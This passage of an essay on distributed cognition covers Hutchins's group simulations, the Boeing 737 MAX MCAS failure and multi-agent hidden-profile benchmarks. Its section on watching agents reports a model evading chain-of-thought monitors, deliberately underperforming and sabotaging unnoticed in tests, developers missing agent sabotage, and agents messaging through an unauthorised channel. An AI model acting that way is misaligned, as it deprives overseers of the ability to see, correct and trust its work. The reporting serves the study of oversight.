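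Waiting to communicate helped members A and B keep the right answer, but they didn't convince D, who still believed in a bird at the end. Late communication therefore preserved the disagreement, and a group that has to act needs some further step to resolve it. One option in Hutchins's simulations is to give a single member authority over the decision. If she receives input from all the others while they receive none from each other, her view follows the overall weight of theirs. If nothing reaches her, their thinking has no effect on the decision. Hutchins gives the example of a ship collision in which somebody had interpreted the situation correctly, but the person in command never received that interpretation.

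UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 5*, a course guide to the chapter, states that it is wrong to assume more communication always makes a group more effective. The simulations support that, since one counterexample refutes an "always". They are much weaker evidence about how often real teams talk too much, because the simulated members can't ask each other for reasons or notice that they all made the same assumption. Real people can do both, as the quartermaster did when he worked out why the novice had put his mark too far from the harbour. In other simulations, some form of communication usually beat none, although the best form depended on the problem.

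A group can also settle on a wrong answer when none of its members is biased. In *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (2026), the philosophers Gabriel and O'Connor describe a model in which people repeatedly choose between options with unknown success rates, such as two medical treatments, and share their results. Even if everyone reasons well, a run of misleading results can persuade the whole group that the better option is worse. The group then stops trying that option and never discovers the mistake. In a 2024 paper, Gabriel and O'Connor found that a moderate confirmation bias can help, because stubborn members keep testing an option that the rest would have dropped, but that a strong bias still does harm.

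The students in the hidden-profile groups left out facts that only one of them had. The simulated groups had the opposite problem, as their members kept passing round a belief they all already held. Both failures are less likely if people form their own view first and then report what the others don't know. Hutchins's navigation team was fairly safe from the second problem, because the sailors on the two sides of the ship took their bearings separately.

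### Overrating one's own understanding

A group can look for a missing explanation only if somebody notices that it is missing, and people are poor at noticing gaps in their own understanding, as Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated in 2002. They asked people to rate from one to seven how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated themselves again. They gave another rating after answering a question that required real understanding, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards.

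People rated their understanding of a device lower once they had tried to explain how it worked. Rozenblit and Keil called their initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The ratings fell much less when the task was to name capital cities, describe a procedure such as baking biscuits or retell the plot of a film, which suggests that the drop was not just modesty after a difficult task. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that the illusion arises partly because people can see many of a device's parts. Someone looking at a bicycle can work out a good deal about it on the spot, and she may mistake what she worked out by looking for something she already knew. Otto would make a similar mistake if he thought he could remember what was in his notebook without it.

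The basic effect has held up better than the well-known claim that explaining policies moderates people's political views. In 2013, Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who had to explain how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it and more moderate in their views. Crawford and Ruscio repeated two of these experiments in 2021, in three studies with more than 1,000 participants in total. People again rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the policies, but their opinions were as extreme as before.

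Believing that others understand something can make people feel that they understand it too, much as having a bicycle in plain view can. Sloman and Rabb (2016) told people about invented natural phenomena, such as a newly discovered rock that glows. They told some people that scientists had explained the phenomenon and others that scientists had not. Neither group read an explanation, but people rated their own understanding higher if they believed that scientists understood the phenomenon. The effect disappeared when the scientists were said to be keeping their explanation secret, so it depended on the explanation seeming to be available.

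People may have answered a slightly different question, such as how easily they could find out. Keeping track of that would be sensible, and it is close to what transactive memory requires. But someone who mistakes being able to find out for understanding will not see any need to ask. If all three engineers feel that they understand the exchange because the company employs someone who does, it might not occur to any of them to call her.

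Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found the same confusion with internet search. Some participants looked up explanations online, such as how a zip works, while others answered without searching. Both groups then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated fields, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even when the search engine had returned no useful answers. Eliseev and Marsh (2023) found the same effect when they compared people who searched for explanations with people who read the same explanations without searching.

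In a related 2011 study, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported that after difficult trivia questions, people were slower to name the colour in which words like "Google" were printed, as though hard questions made them think of computers. This result was among those that failed to replicate when Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* in 2018. The failure doesn't directly affect Fisher and colleagues' ratings, because the two experiments measured different things, but it is a reason to be careful with broad claims that the internet has become part of our memory.

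People can also misjudge how well they are doing while they are still using an AI assistant. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2025), Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population that had worked without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately. A second study, with 452 people, gave similar results. Unlike in the search engine experiment, participants did not have to rate what they could explain once the tool was gone.

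People don't always feel they have learned a lot from AI, though. Melumad and Yun (2025) compared people who learned about a topic from a language model's summary with people who used ordinary web links. Those who read the summary said their knowledge was shallower, and the advice they wrote for others was thinner and less original. They seem to have judged their own knowledge better than the test-takers did, perhaps because a score depends on the person and the tool together, while advice written afterwards depends on what the person remembers.

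## The Boeing 737 MAX: known parts and a misjudged whole

Boeing, like any aircraft manufacturer, employs specialists in every part of its planes. If an organisation understands a system whenever its members between them understand the parts, Boeing should have understood the 737 MAX, a new version of a plane first certified in 1967. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flying as Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both accidents, a faulty sensor caused a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

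Two official investigations examined how Boeing designed MCAS and how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the plane. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) in about five months, with limited access to some information. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which openly criticizes Boeing and the FAA but draws on internal emails and interviews that the earlier review doesn't cite.

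### What MCAS did

In 2011, facing competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing decided to put larger engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new plane. The 737 sits low, and the old engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up. This changed how the plane behaved at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In a steep, fast turn required for certification, the control column offered less resistance as pilots pulled it back, although the rules require the resistance to change smoothly. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found that they didn't solve the problem, and turned to software called MCAS. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), MCAS was meant to keep the plane's handling consistent with that of earlier 737s.

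MCAS worked in four steps:

1. A sensor near the plane's nose measured the angle of attack.
2. If the angle was too high, the flight control computer moved the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail, without any command from the pilots.
3. The nose went down, which reduced the angle of attack.
4. If the sensor still reported a high angle, MCAS could activate again.

The plane has a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor read far too high, the reading could stay high even as the nose dropped, and MCAS would keep pushing it down.

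In the original design, MCAS activated only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline passengers rarely experience, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

The new limit made the plane's safety depend much more on how quickly pilots reacted. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, and Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds. By then the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought pilots could easily correct. At the same rate, the original MCAS would have reached its limit after about two seconds, whatever the pilots did, while the redesigned one could keep moving the stabiliser for about nine.

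Pilots' manuals did not explain any of this. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after the programme's leaders approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the chief technical pilot did. Boeing's chief executive later said the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the plane rather than teach them the details of its systems. But the Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash pointed out that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabiliser, but more slowly.

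### Who knew what

The two investigations show how unevenly knowledge of MCAS was spread before the first crash.

| Who | What they knew | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing engineers working on MCAS | Its new limit, and that it could activate repeatedly | A correct view of how airline pilots would cope with a false activation |
| Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX | That adding MCAS might affect pilot training | That it relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly |
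| The FAA official who approved the change to the manual | That MCAS existed and, according to Boeing, worked only far outside normal flight | That Boeing had just extended it to lower speeds |
| FAA technical staff | Parts of its description, spread over several documents | Which signals it used and how far it could move the stabiliser |
| Airline pilots | A general procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself | That MCAS existed |

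Some of the most important assumptions came from a setting where they were reasonable. Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait a few seconds before responding to a failure, to allow for an ordinary pilot's slower reaction. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, manufacturers seem to have turned this delay into an assumption that any airline pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. The review found no studies to support the guidance, and a NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer response times, even for events the pilots expected.

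In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded this in an internal document that it revised six times between 2015 and 2018, but it never told the FAA or the airlines, because no rule specifically required it to. Boeing already had the result on file, so a rule requiring it to keep its design knowledge would not have helped here.

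The sensor escaped attention for a different reason. When a manufacturer modifies an approved plane, the certification process covers whatever has changed and whatever the changes affect. Boeing had not changed the sensor, and MCAS did not affect it, so it fell outside the process even though it affected MCAS. Some members of the review therefore recommend that the FAA also consider whatever affects the changes.

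Boeing's safety analysis also used a one-in-a-thousand probability that the plane would be in a certain range of flight conditions. According to the review, this figure was for choosing test flights and did not belong in the analysis. Boeing multiplied it by the probability of a hazardous MCAS failure to show that such a failure was rarer than one in ten million. The failure itself could then be as common as one in ten thousand and still meet that limit.

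If pilots cut the power to the stabiliser, they have to move it back by turning a wheel by hand, which becomes harder the faster the plane flies and the further the stabiliser is from where it should be. Members of the review tried Boeing's engineering simulator and found that it did not reproduce the force needed, so even the simulator gave the wrong impression of how hard the wheel was to turn.

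Somebody might have caught these problems by looking at MCAS, its sensor and the pilots together, but Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it submitted to the FAA. Most of its risk analyses covered separate subsystems. Boeing did not update some of the documents when it extended MCAS to low speeds, and nobody designed tests of how pilots would deal with MCAS. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to about 1,500 people at Boeing, while its own office for overseeing the company had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers.

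### Three explanations of the failure

One explanation is that nobody understood the whole. In June 2016, after a test pilot noticed MCAS working against him, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues to ask what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. What-if questions like this test understanding, and a colleague got this one wrong, replying that MCAS would shut down immediately. The chief project engineer, who approved the design, didn't know enough about it to have corrected him.

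Investigators cannot easily prove that nobody understood the danger, though, because they have only what people wrote down or said in interviews. Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick. Its designers may have understood the danger, or they may have made these choices for other reasons.

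Perhaps some people understood but their colleagues didn't listen. In December 2015, an engineer who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether a single sensor failure could make MCAS go wrong. After the 2016 test flight, the same engineer raised concerns about repeated activation. When another engineer asked whether this was a safety issue, a colleague said he didn't think so, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and over time end up with the stabiliser far out of position. That is close to what happened in both accidents. At a meeting two days later, most participants agreed that the problem was not significant.

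These exchanges show that people asked the right questions, but they are weaker evidence of understanding than they may seem. Anyone who searches an estimated 600,000 pages of records after a crash is likely to find some remarks that look prophetic. Boeing also told the committee that its engineers and pilots had discussed whether a faulty sensor could cause repeated activation. They decided against a redesign because they expected crews to handle it with familiar procedures. If this account is right, they connected the sensor with the repeated activation but misjudged how pilots would respond to it.

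A third explanation is that the knowledge existed but incentives discouraged people from bringing it together. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". The participants agreed to keep calling it MCAS internally but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who did certification work for the FAA, and internal procedures that made it harder for them to contact the FAA directly.

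Boeing replies that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that Boeing did so in some communications, and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. But the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA gave MCAS less attention because Boeing had presented it as a change to an existing system and had indicated that MCAS would rarely activate.

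The evidence for the third explanation is strong on what the FAA and the pilots were missing, because the minutes record the motive. The third explanation is weaker on why one Boeing engineer gave another a wrong answer about the sensor, and on why the certification rules left an unchanged part out of the review. The first explanation, that the work was divided so that nobody had to put everything together, accounts for these better. There were warnings, as the second explanation holds, but there is little evidence that anyone had foreseen how a false reading, repeated activation and pilots who had never heard of MCAS would combine.

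So the parts of a system can be well known without the organisation understanding the whole. The MAX is an imperfect test of this, because Boeing was also wrong about one of the parts, the pilots. In a hidden-profile experiment, a group can find the answer by listing everyone's facts, but at Boeing somebody would also have had to work out what the facts meant for a crew in flight.

The events between the two crashes also suggest that sharing a missing fact may not be enough. On 10 November 2018, twelve days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a message that explained MCAS. The Ethiopian plane crashed four months later. The message was not pilot training, and it left the design unchanged. The FAA (2021) listed both the single sensor and the repeated commands as safety issues.

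### Rebuilding an understanding during a failure

The complexity of modern aircraft is one possible explanation for the misjudgement. In the STELLA report (2017), which came out of a workshop on software outages, the safety researcher David Woods claims that as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any single agent's model of it falls rapidly. He is generalising from experience, and nobody has measured how fast the accuracy falls. But the claim fits the outages in the report, which arose from component interactions that the engineers had not anticipated.

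Engineers can't see running software directly, so they infer what it is doing from logs, dashboards and the results of commands. Each of them starts an outage with an incomplete and partly outdated picture of the system. In the cases in the STELLA report, several engineers told each other what they were seeing, tested possible explanations and corrected their own pictures. Together they learned enough to get the system working again, even though none of them had understood it well enough to predict the failure.

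If Woods is right, we should expect everyone at Boeing to have had an incomplete picture of the MAX. But that doesn't explain why nobody put the pictures together, and MCAS itself was not especially complicated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review places the difficulty in the combination of plane and crew, where a small cause can have a very large effect. Software engineers can call in more colleagues and often undo a recent change, while a crew losing control of a plane may have only minutes and can't consult its designers.

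The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted the plane with a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor, and on the next flight MCAS began to push the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised that the stabiliser was moving by itself and told the other two to flip the switches that cut its power. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several of the warnings he had seen in the maintenance log but didn't mention the stabiliser or the switches. The next day's crew struggled against more than 20 MCAS activations without knowing what had worked the day before.

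## What changes when AI agents replace instruments and crew members

An AI agent usually starts a new session in a position similar to that of the second Lion Air crew. It has its training and any notes left for it, but no memory of what worked the day before. Unlike a logbook, it can read the notes, request more data and propose a diagnosis. An agent can therefore take over work done by both the instruments and the people in a cockpit, although it differs from both.

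### A speed card, a pilot and an agent

*Channels and Substrates* (Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher, 2026) restates Hutchins's analysis so that a screen and a colleague are treated alike, because every boundary that information crosses counts as an interface. An agent is then one more thing that information passes through. But Hutchins's method also depended on what the people and instruments in his cockpits were like, and agents differ from them in several ways.

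| Property | Speed card | Pilot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others read its state? | Yes, both pilots see the open page | Only what the pilot says and does | Its messages, files and commands, but not most of the computation behind them |
| Will it behave the same tomorrow? | Yes, until somebody prints a new one | Roughly, thanks to training and habit | Not necessarily, since its output can vary and the provider can change the model |
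| Does it keep what it has learned? | It learns nothing | Yes, and takes it to the next job | Usually only what it or its software saves outside the model |
| Does it interpret or only store? | It only stores | The pilot interprets | It can do both |
| Can one question it? | No | Yes | Yes, but its explanation may not match what produced the answer |
| Can one hold it responsible? | No | Yes | No, only the people and companies behind it |

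Hutchins could explain the cockpit largely without examining the pilots' private thinking because so much of the computation took place between them, where he could see it. An AI agent could read the plane's weight, find the speeds and set the pointers by itself. An observer would then see the weight entered and four pointers move, but would not see the reading aloud and repeating from which Hutchins learned how the cockpit worked.

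"How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds" describes a procedure that crews repeat on every landing. The speed card for a landing weight of 122,000 pounds gives the same speeds on every flight, so an account of one approach largely holds for the next. AI agents can behave differently between models and between runs, so a researcher has to record which model was running and watch the same task several times before describing a procedure.

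Memory matters for both catching errors and adapting. Hutchins's sailors could diagnose each other's mistakes because they had done each other's jobs. An agent that checks another agent's work may run on the same model, so it could do the other's job but may also make the same mistakes. If agents had arrived at the Palau crew's new way of adding up bearings, they would probably have lost it at the end of the session unless one of them had saved it in a file. Like the sailors, they might not have known that there was a new arrangement to write down.

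A pilot who doubts a speed can ask an AI agent where it came from, which is an advantage over a speed card. But the agent generates its reply as new text, and it can give a plausible derivation that it didn't use to produce the speed. People also invent reasons for what they did. An analysis like Hutchins's would treat the explanation as one more representational state to follow and check, like a number that someone has read aloud.

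The value of a cross-check depends partly on who is responsible for the result. When one pilot calls for the flaps and the other moves the handle, both are responsible. Software companies try to keep a person responsible by having agents request permission for certain actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115, and they warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue. In an experiment they cite, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped its task. A researcher who counted every approval as a cross-check would overestimate how well such a system catches errors.

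### When the agent does the interpreting

People have to interpret what an instrument shows. If an MD-80's slats fail to extend, for example, the speed card is no help and a pilot has to work out a safe landing speed. An AI agent with access to the manuals and the plane's data could instead recommend landing at 150 knots (an invented figure). If the recommendation is right, the cockpit as a whole has answered a new what-if question, but the pilots may know no more about the reason than Tom would after telephoning Barbara. They would then have to ask the agent again if the flaps also jammed.

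Machines interpreted data before language models existed. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, interpreted sensor readings by a fixed rule, so an engineer who knew the rule could work out what a faulty sensor would cause. Nobody can yet write out a comparable rule for how a language model reads a set of manuals and arrives at a speed of 150 knots.

A pilot can ask the agent to explain its result and test the explanation with questions, and she may come to understand the problem better than she would have with the card. But this takes time and some interest in the answer, and she can land the plane without it. When the crew had only the card, somebody had to think about the damaged wing to get a speed for it. The agent removes that need, so a cockpit can become more capable while its pilots understand less of what it does.

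### Watching agents at work

Hutchins could hear the crew call out the speeds and see the pointers move. For agents, the nearest equivalents are the messages they exchange, the logs of their commands and file changes, and the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In some ways this record is better than his, because a researcher can search the text, or delete one message and run the rest of the task again, which is impossible with a crew.

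People struggle to keep up with this record, however. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens (fragments of words) per second, while an adult reads the equivalent of about five. Developers often skim or ignore the record. In another study it cites, 94 percent of more than 100 developers failed to notice that an agent had sabotaged their work, and 56 percent accepted malicious code even when a monitor had warned them.

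Long and colleagues built a dashboard that summarises what several coding agents are doing and shows which of them need attention. When 16 developers tried it on short tasks, they completed work 63 percent faster and found it easier to keep track of the agents. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A summary can show that an agent is stuck without showing enough of its work for a developer to judge what it should do instead.

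Written reasoning, or chain of thought, seems to show why an agent did something. Companies use automated monitors to check it for signs of misbehaviour, and how well this works depends on what the model writes down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which calls the overall decline substantial.

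These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide what it was doing. Without such instructions, Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, and OpenAI found no evidence that it concealed reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Although OpenAI was testing its own model, it had little reason to invent a result like this one. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

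Future models may write down even less. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times so that the model can do more work between one written word and the next. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because they fear other companies will take the technique further, until people can't follow a model's reasoning at all.

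Even without any concealment, a model's written reasoning is only partly like a speed bug. The model reads what it has written and continues from there, just as a pilot flies by the pointer. But it can also compute things that it never writes down, and the written steps may not be the ones that determined the answer. Logs of commands and file changes are more dependable, because ordinary software records them as they happen, but they show what an agent did and not why. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied describe much the same gap. They understand agents through outputs, changes, logs and reasoning traces, but are less sure about the decisions behind them.

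An observer also has to know where to look. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents being tested had exchanged messages through a channel nobody had authorised.

### Hidden profiles for groups of agents

If several agents each have part of the information, they face the same problem as the students who had to choose a president. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks called HiddenBench. In one of them, four agents have to choose where to evacuate people. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, and that the other two places, West City and East Town, are ready to take people in. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

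- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A large fire is blocking the truck.

North Hill is the right choice because it still has a driveway, while the bridge is about to flood and the truck is probably stuck in the tunnel. The agents have to connect their clues, whereas the engineers in the telephone fault example only had to count theirs. The height of the river, for instance, matters little until somebody mentions the dam.

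Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7 percent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67 percent in groups, 31 points below its score with all the facts. Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the tasks.

| Correct choices on three tasks | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
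| Facts split, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Facts split, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| Everyone has all the facts | 60.4% | 73.3% |

The agents were better than people at drawing the conclusion from a complete set of facts but worse at assembling those facts. To find out why, Li and colleagues changed the conditions for the GPT-4.1 agents.

| Change | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|
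| None | 23% |
| A secretary agent summarises the discussion each round | 10% |
| Agents know that their information may differ | 37% |
| Agents have instructions to share everything | 47% |
| One of the four agents argues against the others | 49% |
| Every agent has to disclose all its facts at the start | 97% |

The last result is the most informative. It is even higher than the score of single agents with all the facts, perhaps because the groups also discussed them. These agents could connect the river with the dam once both facts had been shared, so they lacked only the habit of sharing them. Summaries didn't help, because a secretary can only repeat what somebody has said. Adding agents didn't help either. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although the groups of seven attempted only five tasks.

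HiddenBench is artificial, since GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and the models tested on it date from 2025 or earlier. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses real contracts, company filings, medical papers and software, and tests eight models, including GPT-5.5. Each problem has a set of facts that together settle the answer, and removing any one of them leaves it open. When these facts were spread among the members of a team, the team's success rate was on average 22.9 percentage points lower than that of a single model that had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the members had to find the facts in the source documents themselves.

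In these problems, the facts that everyone knows don't have to favour a wrong answer, so they are not strict hidden profiles. The gap is large even without that condition, which suggests that the difficulty is more general. Park and colleagues traced part of it to the coordinating agent, which often asked such narrow questions that a member with several relevant facts reported only some of them. Messages from members with nothing to contribute could also make the team's answers worse. On 44 tax problems, some agents received pages of source material but none of the decisive facts. Teams answered correctly 21 percent of the time, and 69 percent of the time when Park and colleagues deleted those agents' messages and reran only the final decision.

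Agents also fail if they exchange the wrong kind of information. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, imagine one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one the company delivered. If each connector is equally likely, both agents put the chance of a match at 50 percent, whichever connector they have seen. They learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, even repeatedly, but if they name the connectors, they can tell whether the two match. In a test with orders and product specifications, combining the agents' estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. Hutchins's simulated groups were similarly limited because their members told each other only how strong their beliefs were.

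But having the facts isn't always enough. Chu and Shen gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, and it looked up the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. With more room to reason, it got all 25 right. The two 2026 studies found failures in models newer than those in HiddenBench, but neither reports results for GPT-6 Astra, so it's uncertain how large the gap is for the strongest current models.

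Training may narrow this gap. When Park and colleagues rewarded a small model only for the quality of the final decision, the coordinator learned to question every member, which it had previously done in 81 percent of cases. It also questioned every member on a new kind of contract, but the decisions hardly improved, so agents can learn to ask everyone without learning to use the answers.

### Agents that forget, and teams modelled on offices

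A language model works from its context, the text available to it at the time. When a session ends or the text becomes too long, the agent loses anything that hasn't been saved. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, argue that it is therefore a mistake to organise agents like a human team. Software engineers divide programs into modules partly because people can hold only a few things in mind at once. This works because people also have long memories, so somebody can usually recall why a strange piece of code is there. Language models, by contrast, can take in a great deal of text at once but retain none of it unless it is saved.

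In one imagined case, an agent finds that one part of a program supplies decimals while another expects whole numbers, and it adds a rounding step to make the program run. Months later, another agent takes the step for a deliberate requirement and builds more code around it. In a second case, agents play the roles of product manager, developer and tester. The manager turns a vague request into a detailed specification for something nobody wanted. A human developer might remember that the company had rejected the idea, but the agents build and test it as specified.

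Wang and colleagues propose to put the memory into the shared environment, as ants do when they lay scent trails. A temporary fix would carry a marker that fades over time:

M(t) = M₀ × e^(−λt)

M₀ is the marker's initial strength, t is the time since then, and λ is its decay rate, which depends on whether the original problem still appears in the data. If the marker's strength halves every 30 days, an eighth would remain after 90 days, and a passing agent could infer that it could probably remove the fix. Agents would also see the whole program, with no closed modules, and numerical penalties would steer them away from its most sensitive parts.

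The argument is conceptual, and the experiments with groups of agents support only part of it. Information does get lost when agents pass messages to one another, as Park and colleagues' 22.9 points show. But the same experiments are also evidence against showing every agent everything, because the teams did worse when they had to find the facts in long documents, and irrelevant pages made some agents a hindrance. Dividing up the material may therefore help language models too, though the best division may differ from the one that suits people. The fading markers also have a weakness, since a fix for a fault that occurs only in winter would look obsolete by summer.

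A shared record outside the agents is useful only if it is accurate. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, tested the accuracy of such records with healthcare and disaster response tasks in which one agent had misleading information. In their illustration, a group correctly answers a question about the north side of an area while its shared record keeps a false claim about the east side. On average, the groups answered 64.7 percent of the questions correctly, scored 43.1 percent for the accuracy of the shared record, and identified the misleading agent 14.3 percent of the time.

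The error stays invisible until a later question concerns the east side. By then, agents that have lost their context have only the record to rely on. When Wan and colleagues had models write broader clinical plans from records that still contained errors, 43 percent of the plans were inconsistent with those based on accurate records. Such a record has no built-in check like the triangle on a ship's chart. Requiring agents to check each claim against trusted sources before recording it considerably improved the records and also improved the answers.

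People need to be able to read the record too. Wang and colleagues accept that companies will want a separate layer through which people can follow and control the agents. But if agents coordinate through penalties and fading weights, an observer like Hutchins would find little that resembles a spoken bearing or a pencil line. The agents might produce well-organised software much as people crossing a lawn produce an efficient network of paths, with no representation of the overall plan that anybody could consult.

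### Whether language models understand

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue that such models do understand. Drawing on research into the computations inside models, they distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding of a thing if it represents that thing in the same way across its many forms. It understands the state of the world if it connects such representations and keeps them up to date, as a model trained on Othello moves keeps track of the board. It has principled understanding if it replaces memorised facts with a compact method that generates them. For example, a small model that learned to add numbers on a clock face first memorised the sums and later developed a general procedure, which also worked for sums it had never seen. This is similar to replacing the table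 of falling distances with the formula.

One objection is that nothing can understand unless it is conscious or has beliefs. Anyone who agrees with Searle about the Chinese room will also say that running a program is never enough for understanding. The definition of understanding used here doesn't require consciousness, so anyone who raises this objection is proposing a stricter one.

A more troublesome objection is that good answers can come from a patchwork of shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz themselves report that models often use several different mechanisms side by side for the same task. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model of the same general type as large language models on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits well, but when they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. The result shows that accurate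 prediction isn't proof that a model has learned the underlying principles, though this model was too small and specialised to show that large language models lack them.

It is reasonable to conclude that a model can understand one subject and not another, and that its fluency is a poor guide to which ones it understands. The claim that language models understand is too broad to be informative, as is the claim that people understand the telephone network.

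In the cockpit with the jammed slats, if the agent grasps how wing area, weight and speed depend on each other, the cockpit contains an understanding of the problem even though neither pilot has it. The pilots can then ask the agent further what-if questions with some confidence, but the cockpit loses that understanding if the connection fails, and the understanding may change when the provider updates the model. If the agent reached 150 knots through shortcuts, the cockpit contains no understanding of why that speed is right. The agent's next answer could be badly wrong without sounding any different, so the crew would need to check each one independently.

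Philosophers who disagree about groups will also disagree about this cockpit. On Delarivière's account, the agent's abilities can count towards what the whole system understands, however the agent acquired them. Boyd requires the members to recognise that they are contributing to a shared goal, and it is unclear whether an agent does. Giere would say that only the pilots can know anything, so if they merely accept the landing speed, nobody in the cockpit understands it, even though it is safe.

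## What people understand of software and proofs produced by AI

Developers can be in the same position as those pilots, with a program that works but without knowing why it works. This was possible long before AI wrote any code. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur explained why it matters in his 1985 essay "Programming as Theory Building".

### The theory of a program

Naur argued that programmers' own understanding of a program, which he called its theory, is a more important product of their work than the program text. A programmer who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the work it supports and why that part is the way it is, and can see how to change the program when the work changes. This is close to the definition of understanding used here, since seeing how to change the program amounts to answering what-if questions.

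One of Naur's examples is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular machine. One group wrote it, and a second group wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the compiler's full text, extensive documentation that included discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first group, but still often proposed patches that ignored what the compiler's structure already made possible. Members of the first group spotted these cases at once and suggested simpler solutions. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without such advice, Naur could still see the original structure, but shapeless additions had made that structure useless.

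Naur concluded that nobody can write a theory down completely. Someone who has the theory can notice when a new request resembles something the program already does, and he thought no set of rules could capture this kind of resemblance. In his view, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running, and a new team can't revive the theory from documents alone. He would rather let the new team start again.

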